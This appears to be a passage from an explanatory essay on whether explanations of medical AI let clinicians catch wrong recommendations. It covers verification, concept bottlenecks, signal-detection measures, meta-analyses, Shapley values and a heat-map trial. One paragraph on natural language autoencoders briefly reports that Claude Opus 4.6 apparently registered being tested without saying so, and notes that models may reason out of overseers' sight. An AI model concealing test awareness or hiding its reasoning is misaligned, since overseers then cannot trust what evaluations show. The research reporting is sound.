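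The last candidate is the model's track record. If 30 of every 100 patients it flagged in a validation study turned out to have cancer, and this patient resembles the people in the study, the radiologist has a good reason to take the flag seriously, even if she knows nothing about the texture. But the figure is the same for every flagged patient, so it can't help her tell which of them have cancer.

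A more detailed record can help with some individual cases. Fok and Weld note that a camera's automatic exposure usually works but fails in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. A radiologist could do the same if she knew that the model did badly on patients with scarred lungs. This works only when she can recognise the condition that causes errors, and the conditions under which an unnamed feature fails may also have no name.

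A model can also have a good record because it relies on the wrong feature. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for detecting COVID-19 that had learned which institution an image came from. Such a model can score well as long as the sickest patients go to the same hospitals, but fail at a new one. Testing at other hospitals is the obvious safeguard, but it exposed no weakness in the race-recognition networks, whose hidden pattern was present everywhere the researchers looked.

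### The argument for verification

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Their test of improvement is complementary performance, where the person and the model together do better than either would alone.

Tracing a path through a maze is easier than finding one, and a standard problem in computer science has the same property. The task is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Twenty points allow about 3.5 billion colourings (3²⁰), and as networks grow, every known method of finding a valid one can become too slow to use. But anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each line once, so a network with 40 lines takes 40 quick checks. A person can therefore check a model's colouring even if the model found it through features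 that nobody can name.

Explanations that let a person verify an answer are valuable even when the model is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and a model that is right only 10% of the time. If the model's explanations let her recognise every correct answer, she can accept those without having to trust the model and classify the rest herself. Her expected accuracy rises from 80% to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

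To support their claim, they compiled a table of 29 results from published experiments and marked whether the explanations in each allowed verification. Five entries clearly show people and models together outperforming either alone, and these are the only five marked as allowing verification. One is the maze task, and the others involve trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia articles, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people answered with an interactive system. In 21 entries, including predictions of reoffending and a study of sepsis treatment, people and models together did not outperform the better of the two. In the remaining three, they did, but so did people who saw only the model's recommendation and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

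The match is striking, but Fok and Weld assigned the marks knowing the results, and they describe no independent rating. Some of the marks are debatable. They judged that written rationales for logic problems did not allow verification, although a reader can often check a logical argument step by step. They also gave opposite marks to two studies in which people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts. The successful study used interactive explanations and the failed one used static explanations, which might explain the difference. The five successes also come from tasks with definite answers that people can look up or work out, so the table can't separate the effect of a good explanation from the effect of an easily checked task.

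Complementary performance, in which the person and the model together are more accurate than either alone, is also a demanding standard. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a doctor 70%. An explanation could help the doctor catch many of the model's errors, but the pair might still not exceed 95% because she might also override some correct answers. An explanation can therefore fail Fok and Weld's test even if it helped her tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

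Their argument is stronger than their table. If an explanation contains nothing that bears on whether the answer is right, a reviewer who uses it to accept or reject the answer is guessing. They allow an exception when an explanation reveals an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but they think such cases are rare because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons. A faulty explanation can also accompany a correct answer, so a reviewer who finds a fault still has to solve the problem from scratch.

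### Faithfulness and verifiability

An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful. Fok and Weld note that people often reach an answer by intuition and then construct an argument for it. The argument misdescribes how they reached the answer, but anyone can still check whether it holds. Similarly, software could flag an X-ray because of an invisible texture and then search the image for a nodule to show the radiologist. The nodule would be good evidence even though it played no part in the prediction. But software that searches for supporting evidence may leave out evidence against its answer, so the radiologist would also need to look at the rest of the X-ray.

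A complete list of a large model's weights is perfectly faithful to the model, but nobody could use it to check a diagnosis. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) draw a similar distinction between explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, and justification, which gives reasons for thinking the judgement is good. They complain that research on explainable AI has concentrated on explanation.

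Faithful explanations may still be useful over many cases, however. Fok and Weld limit their claim to single, isolated decisions, and accept that faithful explanations can teach people about a model's abilities over time and help developers find faults. In the invented mammography case, an analyst with faithful explanations for 5,000 patients might notice that phrases from one clinic's template kept appearing near the top. The hospital could then correct the model or warn its doctors, who would then have something to check in each case. But the analyst would have to recognise what the explanations have in common, which is much harder if it is a texture rather than a phrase.

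Explanations that people can't use to check a recommendation may also do harm. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, examine why the law asks decision-makers to give reasons. One purpose is to make people think harder about decisions they must justify. They argue that this pressure has no effect on a model, but that giving reasons still serves to make a decision seem authoritative and acceptable. If they are right, an explanation may persuade the recipient without improving the decision.

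### Is validation enough?

Some philosophers and doctors think a medical model needs only a good track record. Hatherley and colleagues describe the argument of the philosopher Alex John London, who pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. London argued that patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain it. Simpler models may be less accurate, so he called a blanket preference for them "simply a lethal prejudice" unless they bring another benefit that outweighs the risk. The public may agree, since two citizens' juries were less inclined to favor interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other fields.

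Babic and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), and Ghassemi and colleagues, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), doubt that explanations added to a finished model are reliable enough to reassure anyone about a particular decision. They would put more weight on careful testing of how well the system performs.

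Hatherley and colleagues share those doubts about added explanations, but they defend models that are interpretable from the start. Their main objection to London is that accuracy does not guarantee better health. A prediction helps a patient only if a doctor responds to it sensibly, and people tend to reject software they find opaque, especially if they are experts or have seen it make a mistake. So a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand and use could do more good than a more accurate one they ignore. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that interpretable models are often just as accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful measurements.

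The comparison with aspirin only partly supports London's argument, because drug trials measure what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas a validation study usually measures only whether a model's predictions match known outcomes. A trial comparing the patients of doctors who had the software with the patients of doctors who did not would be a closer equivalent. It would also answer much of Hatherley and colleagues' objection, since its results would include the effects of doctors ignoring or misusing the advice. But their own argument depends on how doctors behave, and a preference for understandable software is not evidence that doctors using it catch more errors.

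Even an excellent trial would not show that a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation, as the US exemption requires. It would help a hospital decide whether to adopt a model and a regulator decide whether to let the maker sell it. A doctor who relied on the trial could reasonably follow most of the model's recommendations, but she would not have reviewed the basis for any of them, except in the thin sense of knowing how often the model is right. When a model relies on features nobody can name, its accuracy rate may be the most honest basis available, which is a reason to regulate the model as a device.

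### Giving the features names

Developers can try to avoid the problem by making a model work through ideas that people already use. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, mention concept bottleneck models as one way to do this. Such a model has two parts. The first, g, takes an image x and estimates a list of named concepts, such as whether a mammogram shows a mass with spiky edges. The second, f, sees only that list and predicts the outcome:

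ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here ĉ is the list of estimated concepts and ŷ is the prediction. To train the model, developers need images for which people have recorded both the true outcome y and the true value of each concept, c₁, c₂ and so on. If they train both parts together, they minimise the total over all the images of

L(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where L measures the size of an error. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises wrong concepts. The number λ sets how much the concepts matter.

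The bottleneck lets a reviewer check part of the computation, because each concept is a claim about the patient. If the software reports a spiky mass, the radiologist can look for one. If she finds that the mass is smooth, she can correct the entry and let f recalculate the risk. She still has to judge whether f gives each concept a sensible weight.

The weakness is leakage, where the concept values carry information that their names don't describe. The first part usually produces probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose it gives 0.91 for a spiky mass in most patients who have one, but 0.93 when the image also contains a faint texture associated with cancer. The radiologist would read both numbers as "spiky mass present", while f could learn to assign a much higher risk to 0.93. Joint training encourages this because it reduces the first term in the formula and barely increases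 the second. If she corrected a mistaken concept value, she would also remove the hidden signal, and the new risk estimate might be wrong in ways she could not anticipate.

Developers can limit leakage by training the two parts separately and rounding each concept to yes or no. With ten such concepts, f can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of patient, which leaves little room for extra information. A concept bottleneck can thus keep an unnamed feature such as the texture out of a prediction, but the model will be less accurate if the texture helps to predict cancer, and the radiologist will still not know what the feature is.

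Researchers are also trying to describe the features that an ordinary model has already learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to do this for language models. At each step, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called an activation. One copy of the model turns the activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to register that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its answer. Other methods supported those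 findings.

The method rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction of the activation, and does not directly reward true ones. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is no correct description to compare with. A false description can still produce a good reconstruction, because the two copies could in principle use almost any text as a code. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a small open model in which researchers began the training with implausible descriptions. The finished system reconstructed the activations nearly as well as a normal one, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform that hosts these tools, warns users that the tools can confabulate, or produce incorrect explanations.

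Two laboratories have scaled back their efforts to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, and now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output and chain of thought may miss problems. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

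These tools serve researchers investigating a model, who can compare a description with other evidence over days or weeks. A doctor with one patient would have to take the description on trust unless it mentioned something she could check. If a description of the invented mammography model referred to one clinic's template, she could ask why the patient had gone to that clinic, and the answer would be informative even if the tool was often wrong. She would have no such question to ask about a description of an unfamiliar texture in a lung.

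## How do we measure whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

A test that mixes right and wrong recommendations yields two measures. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and the false override rate is the share of right recommendations that they override. A study needs both because a reviewer who overrides everything has a detection rate of 100% without having judged anything.

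Researchers also have to decide which recommendations were wrong, usually by comparing them with a biopsy, an expert's label or a later outcome. A later outcome can be an unfair test of reviewers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets on people who received AI advice, including one in which participants predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. The model was wrong in 33% of those cases, and nobody could have foreseen some of the outcomes, as with Fok and Weld's loan applicants.

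### Telling right from wrong, and being willing to override

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem in signal detection, the theory of how people pick out a signal from noise. In this theory, a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each recommendation looks and overrides it if the impression passes some threshold. The theory's measure of discrimination, d-prime, is the average gap in suspiciousness between wrong and right recommendations:

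d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 10% gives about −1.28. If a reviewer overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often, d′ is zero. The formula assumes that a reviewer's impressions of right and wrong recommendations follow bell curves of equal width.

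A second number, the criterion, describes where the reviewer puts the threshold:

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false override rate)]

A higher c means the reviewer is more reluctant to override any recommendation. (Berger and colleagues count acceptances instead of overrides, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged.) Together, d′ and c distinguish people who have become better at spotting errors from those who have only become more trusting or more suspicious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same formulas to people checking AI-assisted work, describes over-reliance as a threshold for acceptance that is too lenient for the stakes.

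Many studies give each participant only a few wrong recommendations, so rates of 0% and 100% are common, and z is infinite for both. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the numerator of each rate and 1 to the denominator. A reviewer who catches none of four wrong recommendations then has a rate of 0.5/5, or 10%.

### A hundred recommendations

In an invented example, a model gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. One group of reviewers sees only the recommendations, and a similar group also sees explanations. Because each recommendation has only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always gives the correct decision.

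| | Recommendation alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations overridden (of 80) | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 20) | 8 | 5 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 81 |
| False override rate | 10% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 40% | 25% |
| d′ | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| c | 0.77 | 1.16 |

Accuracy is 81% with explanations and 80% without, but the reviewers with explanations catch fewer errors. They override four fewer correct recommendations and detect three fewer wrong ones, for a net gain of one correct decision. Their d′ is almost the same as the other group's, so they are about as good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones and are just more likely to accept a recommendation.

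Suppose the reviewers would make 70 correct decisions without the model, and the model alone makes 80. The group with explanations achieves complementary performance because it makes 81 correct decisions, more than either the reviewers or the model would make alone. The group that catches more errors only matches the model's 80. If the explanations had helped people tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, they might have caught 12 errors with the same eight false overrides. That would give 84 correct decisions, a detection rate of 60% and a d′ of 1.53.

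Whether the extra acceptance is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The group without explanations accepts 12 wrong recommendations and overrides 8 right ones, while the group with explanations accepts 15 wrong ones and overrides 4 right ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation does twice as much harm as overriding a right one, the total harm is 32 units without explanations (12 × 2 + 8) and 34 with them (15 × 2 + 4).

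If overriding a right recommendation is as bad as accepting a wrong one, a reviewer who wants to be correct as often as possible should be reluctant to override a good model. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the best threshold for overriding as the odds that a recommendation is right, multiplied by a ratio of harms and benefits. With equal stakes and 80 right recommendations in 100, a reviewer should override only on evidence that is at least four times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. With 95 right in 100, the evidence should be at least 19 times as likely. Experimenters often want more wrong recommendations than a good model would produce, so that they have enough to count. But participants who notice the errors may become more willing to override than they would be at work.

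In real data too, a procedure can be more accurate overall but catch fewer of the model's errors. Berger and colleagues calculated what would happen if a person and a model judged each case separately and a second person, who had not seen the model's answer, broke any tie. Across the ten datasets, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the model's advice, but about 12 points less accurate when the model was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the model was right 77% of the time and the tiebreakers often agreed with it.

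*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that AI recommendations can shift people's decision threshold without significantly changing their accuracy. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words that included deliberately misleading clues. Some had no help, while others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without explanations. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence than the unaided group to say that a theme was present, and the difference was largest for those who also saw explanations. Because d′ here measures how well people detected themes, not AI errors, the experiment does not show whether recommendations affected people's ability to catch those errors.

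### Why a study needs three groups

To learn what an explanation contributes, researchers need one group of reviewers with no model, one with only the recommendation and one with the recommendation and its explanation. In the invented example, comparing only the first and third groups would show a gain of 11 correct decisions, but 10 of those came from the recommendation. A study without the unaided group would isolate the explanation's effect, but it could not show whether people who accepted wrong recommendations were misled by them or would have made the same mistakes anyway.

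Some researchers instead take the same person through the stages in order. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study that showed people the prediction and the explanation at different stages of a single decision, to measure the effect of each. Asking for a first decision also identifies cases where the person had already reached the software's answer. If a doctor already thinks that a mole is harmless and the software classifies it as harmless too, her final answer doesn't show whether she relied on the software. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes such cases from its measures of reliance.

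Two measures use only the cases in which a person's first decision conflicts with the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when they were wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance, and about half used these two measures. The most common measure was the accuracy of the final decision, which 16 studies reported. Other measures counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but not whether they were right to do so.

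In Berger and colleagues' data, people who initially disagreed with the model adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The 80% alone would overstate how well they detected errors. They also kept their own answer in 66% of the cases where the model was right, so much of the 80% came from a general reluctance to switch. The formula above gives a d′ of only about 0.43 for these rates. Four of the datasets also included conditions with explanations, 16 in total, covering about 50,000 further decisions. In those conditions, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in either discrimination or willingness to accept advice.

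Staged designs have their own weaknesses. People may improve with practice between stages, or remember the cases. Committing to an answer first may also change how they treat the advice.

### An override is not always a detection

A study of ear disease shows that a count of overrides can be misleading. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear, nose and throat doctors (three professors and ten residents) to diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums. For the main diagnosis, the doctors chose between chronic infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. Three months later, they saw the same photographs in a new order, with a model's diagnosis but no explanation. The model diagnosed 95 of the 100 correctly.

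The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the model's answer in 395 of these, and 95.9% of the resulting diagnoses were right. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 33 of those diagnoses (31.7%) were right. The study's counts imply that the model was right in at least 64 of the 104 rejections. In the remaining wrong diagnoses, at most seven, the doctor replaced the model's wrong answer with another wrong one, which is possible because there were three options.

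The 13 doctors each saw five misdiagnosed photographs, which made 65 wrong recommendations. They rejected and corrected 33 of these, about half, so the figure of 31.7% is not a detection rate. They also mistakenly rejected at least 64 of the 1,235 right recommendations, or about 5%. Right recommendations were 19 times as common as wrong ones, so even this low rate produced more mistaken rejections than detections. A hospital that logged only how often its doctors overrode this model would learn very little about whether they were catching its errors.

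In 33 further assessments, a doctor's first diagnosis was right and matched the model's, but the second was wrong. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary inconsistency over three months rather than to the advice. A study that recorded only final decisions would have counted them as false overrides.

Junior residents gave the right answer in 8 of the 48 cases where they rejected the model's recommendation, compared with 14 of 30 for senior residents and 11 of 26 for professors. These numbers are small. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice may explain part of the improvement between sessions. The researchers also left out photographs on which their two expert labellers disagreed, so the set probably contained few of the hardest cases.

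### What the pooled studies found

Several reviews combine the results of many experiments. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study assigned different people to different kinds of support and measured the share of correct decisions. Haag expressed the results as standardised mean differences, which are the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores among people.

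Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations over advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people who had only the advice. Explained advice improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no support at all (4,589 participants), so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself. Haag found no significant difference among feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals, which show how the input would have to change to alter the model's output.

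Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied the stricter test of complementary performance, which requires a person and an AI together to do better than either alone. They collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on a similar standardised scale, although the researchers found signs that journals had favoured positive results for this comparison. The combination did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

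The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people outperformed the AI on their own, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People alone were 81% accurate at classifying birds, the AI was 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. People alone were only 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73% accurate, and together they reached 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers will be least able to catch errors in the tasks where they most need the model.

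*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies that each had at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen tested whether explanations affected performance. Explanations helped in five, made no difference in six and hurt in two. This is a count of results, not a pooled estimate, so a small study has the same weight as a large one.

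### What the averages leave out

The small benefit that Haag found may be an overestimate. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in studies with some concerns, and 0.28 in studies with a high risk. The risk was often high because the researchers had not described how they assigned people to groups or had excluded participants afterwards. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

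The averages also combine very different tasks. Haag included only tasks with a fixed set of answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination fell short by 0.27 in decisions of that kind. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination came out 0.19 ahead, but that gain was not statistically significant. In Jackson and colleagues' review, 29 of the 45 studies used images or video, 12 used simulated AI, and only two took place in real clinics. Of the 22 reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people.

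Haag's most serious limitation for studying independent review is that it pooled accuracy, not error rates. When a model is usually right, persuading people to accept more of its advice can raise their accuracy, as in the invented example. A positive average effect could therefore come from people getting better at telling right advice from wrong, or from their being persuaded to accept more of it. Haag could not test whether the benefit depended on the model's accuracy because too few studies reported the information needed. Vaccaro and colleagues raise a related concern about medicine and bail decisions, where a rare error can do so much harm that a person who catches it is worth having even if average accuracy falls.

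Few medical studies can show which explanation is right. Only 13 of Jackson and colleagues' 45 studies reported results separately for right and wrong advice, and only two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice. The more detailed studies had conflicting results. In two, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in it, as a reviewable basis should. In three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Two of those three are among the five studies in which explanations improved overall performance.

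Recent experiments outside medicine have found similar patterns. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, but their effect on whether people followed the advice was not measurably different for right and wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on the AI mostly when it was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

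## Do feature attributions help reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

Feature attributions seldom help reviewers catch wrong recommendations, although they can help when the error comes from an input that the reviewer can name and check. Attribution scores could supply the "key variables" that the FDA found missing from its mammography example. But the scores describe the model, and the reviewer still has to use them to reach a judgement about the patient.

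### Sharing out a prediction

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) calls Shapley values the de facto standard for feature attribution. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In machine learning, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output.

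In the invented mammography case, the model's input consists of the patient's health record fields and the text of the radiologist's report. The model can't run with either part missing, so the attribution software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the resulting estimates. Suppose the average estimate is 0.9% when neither part comes from this patient, 1.5% when only the record fields do, 1.9% when only the report text does, and 3.1% when both do.

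How much a part adds depends on whether the model already has the other one. The Shapley value averages over the possible orders:

| Order in which the model receives the parts | Record fields add | Report text adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fields, then text | 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 | 3.1 − 1.5 = 1.6 |
| Text, then fields | 3.1 − 1.9 = 1.2 | 1.9 − 0.9 = 1.0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.9 | 1.3 |

For any number of inputs d, the score of input i is

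φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is a set of inputs that does not include i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the average output when the model has only those inputs from the patient. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, which is one half for both sets in the example. With 20 inputs, there are 2²⁰ combinations to evaluate, more than a million, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

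The scores of 0.9 and 1.3 add up to 2.2 points, the gap between the patient's 3.1% and the average of 0.9%. But they are easy to misread, because replacing her report text with other women's would lower the estimate by 1.6 points, not 1.3. The two parts add 0.6 points more together than they do separately, and the formula gives half of that to each. The doctor sees only the two final scores, which don't show this interaction.

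He can see from these numbers that the report mattered more than the record, but he can't tell whether the score of 1.3 came from a description of a suspicious mass or from the stock phrases of one clinic's template. He would naturally conclude, wrongly, that the radiologist saw something worrying.

The software could score each phrase separately, but the template's phrases always appear together, and Shapley values split the credit equally among inputs that play the same role. If ten phrases shared the 1.3 points, each would get 0.13, and a single field such as family history could outrank them all. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs one at a time cannot correctly describe even some very simple models when a group of inputs is correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. That might bring the template's phrases together, but somebody would still have to recognise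 what they had in common.

### Heat maps of an image

For each pixel in an image, software often calculates a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then colours the pixels with the largest values to produce a saliency map. Raw gradients tend to be noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image with random specks added. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference image, often black, and gradually changes it into the real image. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness.

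All of these maps show a location. If a model relies on a texture the radiologist can't see, the radiologist sees colour over tissue that looks normal. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) quotes Cynthia Rudin's objection that saliency maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking".

### Compared with what?

An attribution compares the case with something else, called the baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the scores completely. The calculation above compared the patient with women in general. If the developer compared her only with other patients of the same clinic, the template phrases would score close to zero, because all of those patients have them too. Both sets of scores would be correct for their baselines, but only the first would give the doctor any hint of the problem.

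Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in what they substitute for a missing input. Some use a fixed value, such as zero or the average. Others draw values at random, either from all the data or only from cases similar to the one being explained. Drawing only from similar cases makes the scores reflect correlations in the data as well as the model's behaviour, so an input that the model ignores can get a high score. The versions fell into groups that ranked the inputs differently, and none was best on all the researchers' technical measures.

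A doctor who sees a bar chart of scores would not normally know which version produced it. If two programs gave him different charts for the same patient and model, he could not tell which to use, because both might be free of mistakes.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They considered a user who wants to know what the model would do if one input changed a little. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise her chance of approval, and a hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

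Their main theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have got alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose the user has a rule for deciding from the scores which of two behaviours the model has, such as rising or falling. The rule's sensitivity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour that it can guarantee for every possible model, and its specificity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

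specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that guarantees 90% for one behaviour can therefore guarantee at most 10% for the other. Someone could do as well by ignoring the scores and guessing at random.

A model with only one input shows why. Suppose it estimates risk from age alone, gives a woman of 50 a risk of 3%, and gives an average risk of 1% across the baseline. By completeness, the score for age must be 2 percentage points. Two models that meet these conditions produce the same score even if one gives higher estimates just after 50 and the other gives lower ones, so she cannot learn from the score whether her estimate will go up or down on her next birthday. With several inputs, completeness fixes only the total of the scores, and the proof uses linearity to determine each one.

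The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the input can vary over a range around the patient's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the set of models the developer might have trained is rich enough that, for any chosen behavior near the patient, it includes models that behave that way there but differently farther away. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

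Even without a guarantee for every possible model, attributions might still work for most models that training produces. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then checked whether the attributions showed which way an input moved the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

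Despite the theorem, all the usual methods describe a linear model correctly, and the gradient gives the effect of a very small change in the input. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with the input changed. In one of their examples, a hospital wants to know whether a model responds to ten pixels of a watermark. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of models that respond to those pixels, with no false alarms. An analyst could test the mammography model more simply, by deleting the stock phrases from the report and rerunning the model, but she would first have to think of testing those phrases.

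The theorem also concerns what the model does, not whether a recommendation is right. A heat map that leads a radiologist to a nodule is useful to her even if it would fail Bilodeau and colleagues' test. So measuring how feature attributions affect reviewers requires separate experiments.

### Heat maps over the wrong part of the X-ray

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to assess written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition) was a cause. According to The Hospitalist, they saw two cases without AI, then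 six with an AI model's predictions, then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

Three of the six AI predictions came from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows that model's heat map for one patient without pneumonia. The colours lie over bones, where low density is a sign of age, rather than over the lungs.

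Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions (this differs slightly from the table because of rounding). The improvement was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The result is therefore compatible with the heat maps undoing more than half of the loss or adding slightly to it. But even at the top of that range, clinicians with the heat maps would have been less accurate than clinicians with no AI.

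The biased predictions mainly reduced clinicians' specificity, meaning that they more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have. The heat maps did little to change this. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

The trial was a web survey with no real patients, and its participants were younger than average, with a median age of 34. It reported accuracy, not detection rates. Even so, it is strong evidence against relying on heat maps, because the conditions favoured them. The models' fault was simple, doctors had a word for it, and it was visible in the picture. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both what a heat map is and what this one means. A coloured collarbone does not show that the model is relying on age. To catch the error,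 a clinician had to notice that the colour was in the wrong place and conclude that the prediction was worthless. The clinician then had to diagnose the patient without it.

### Faults that nobody suspects

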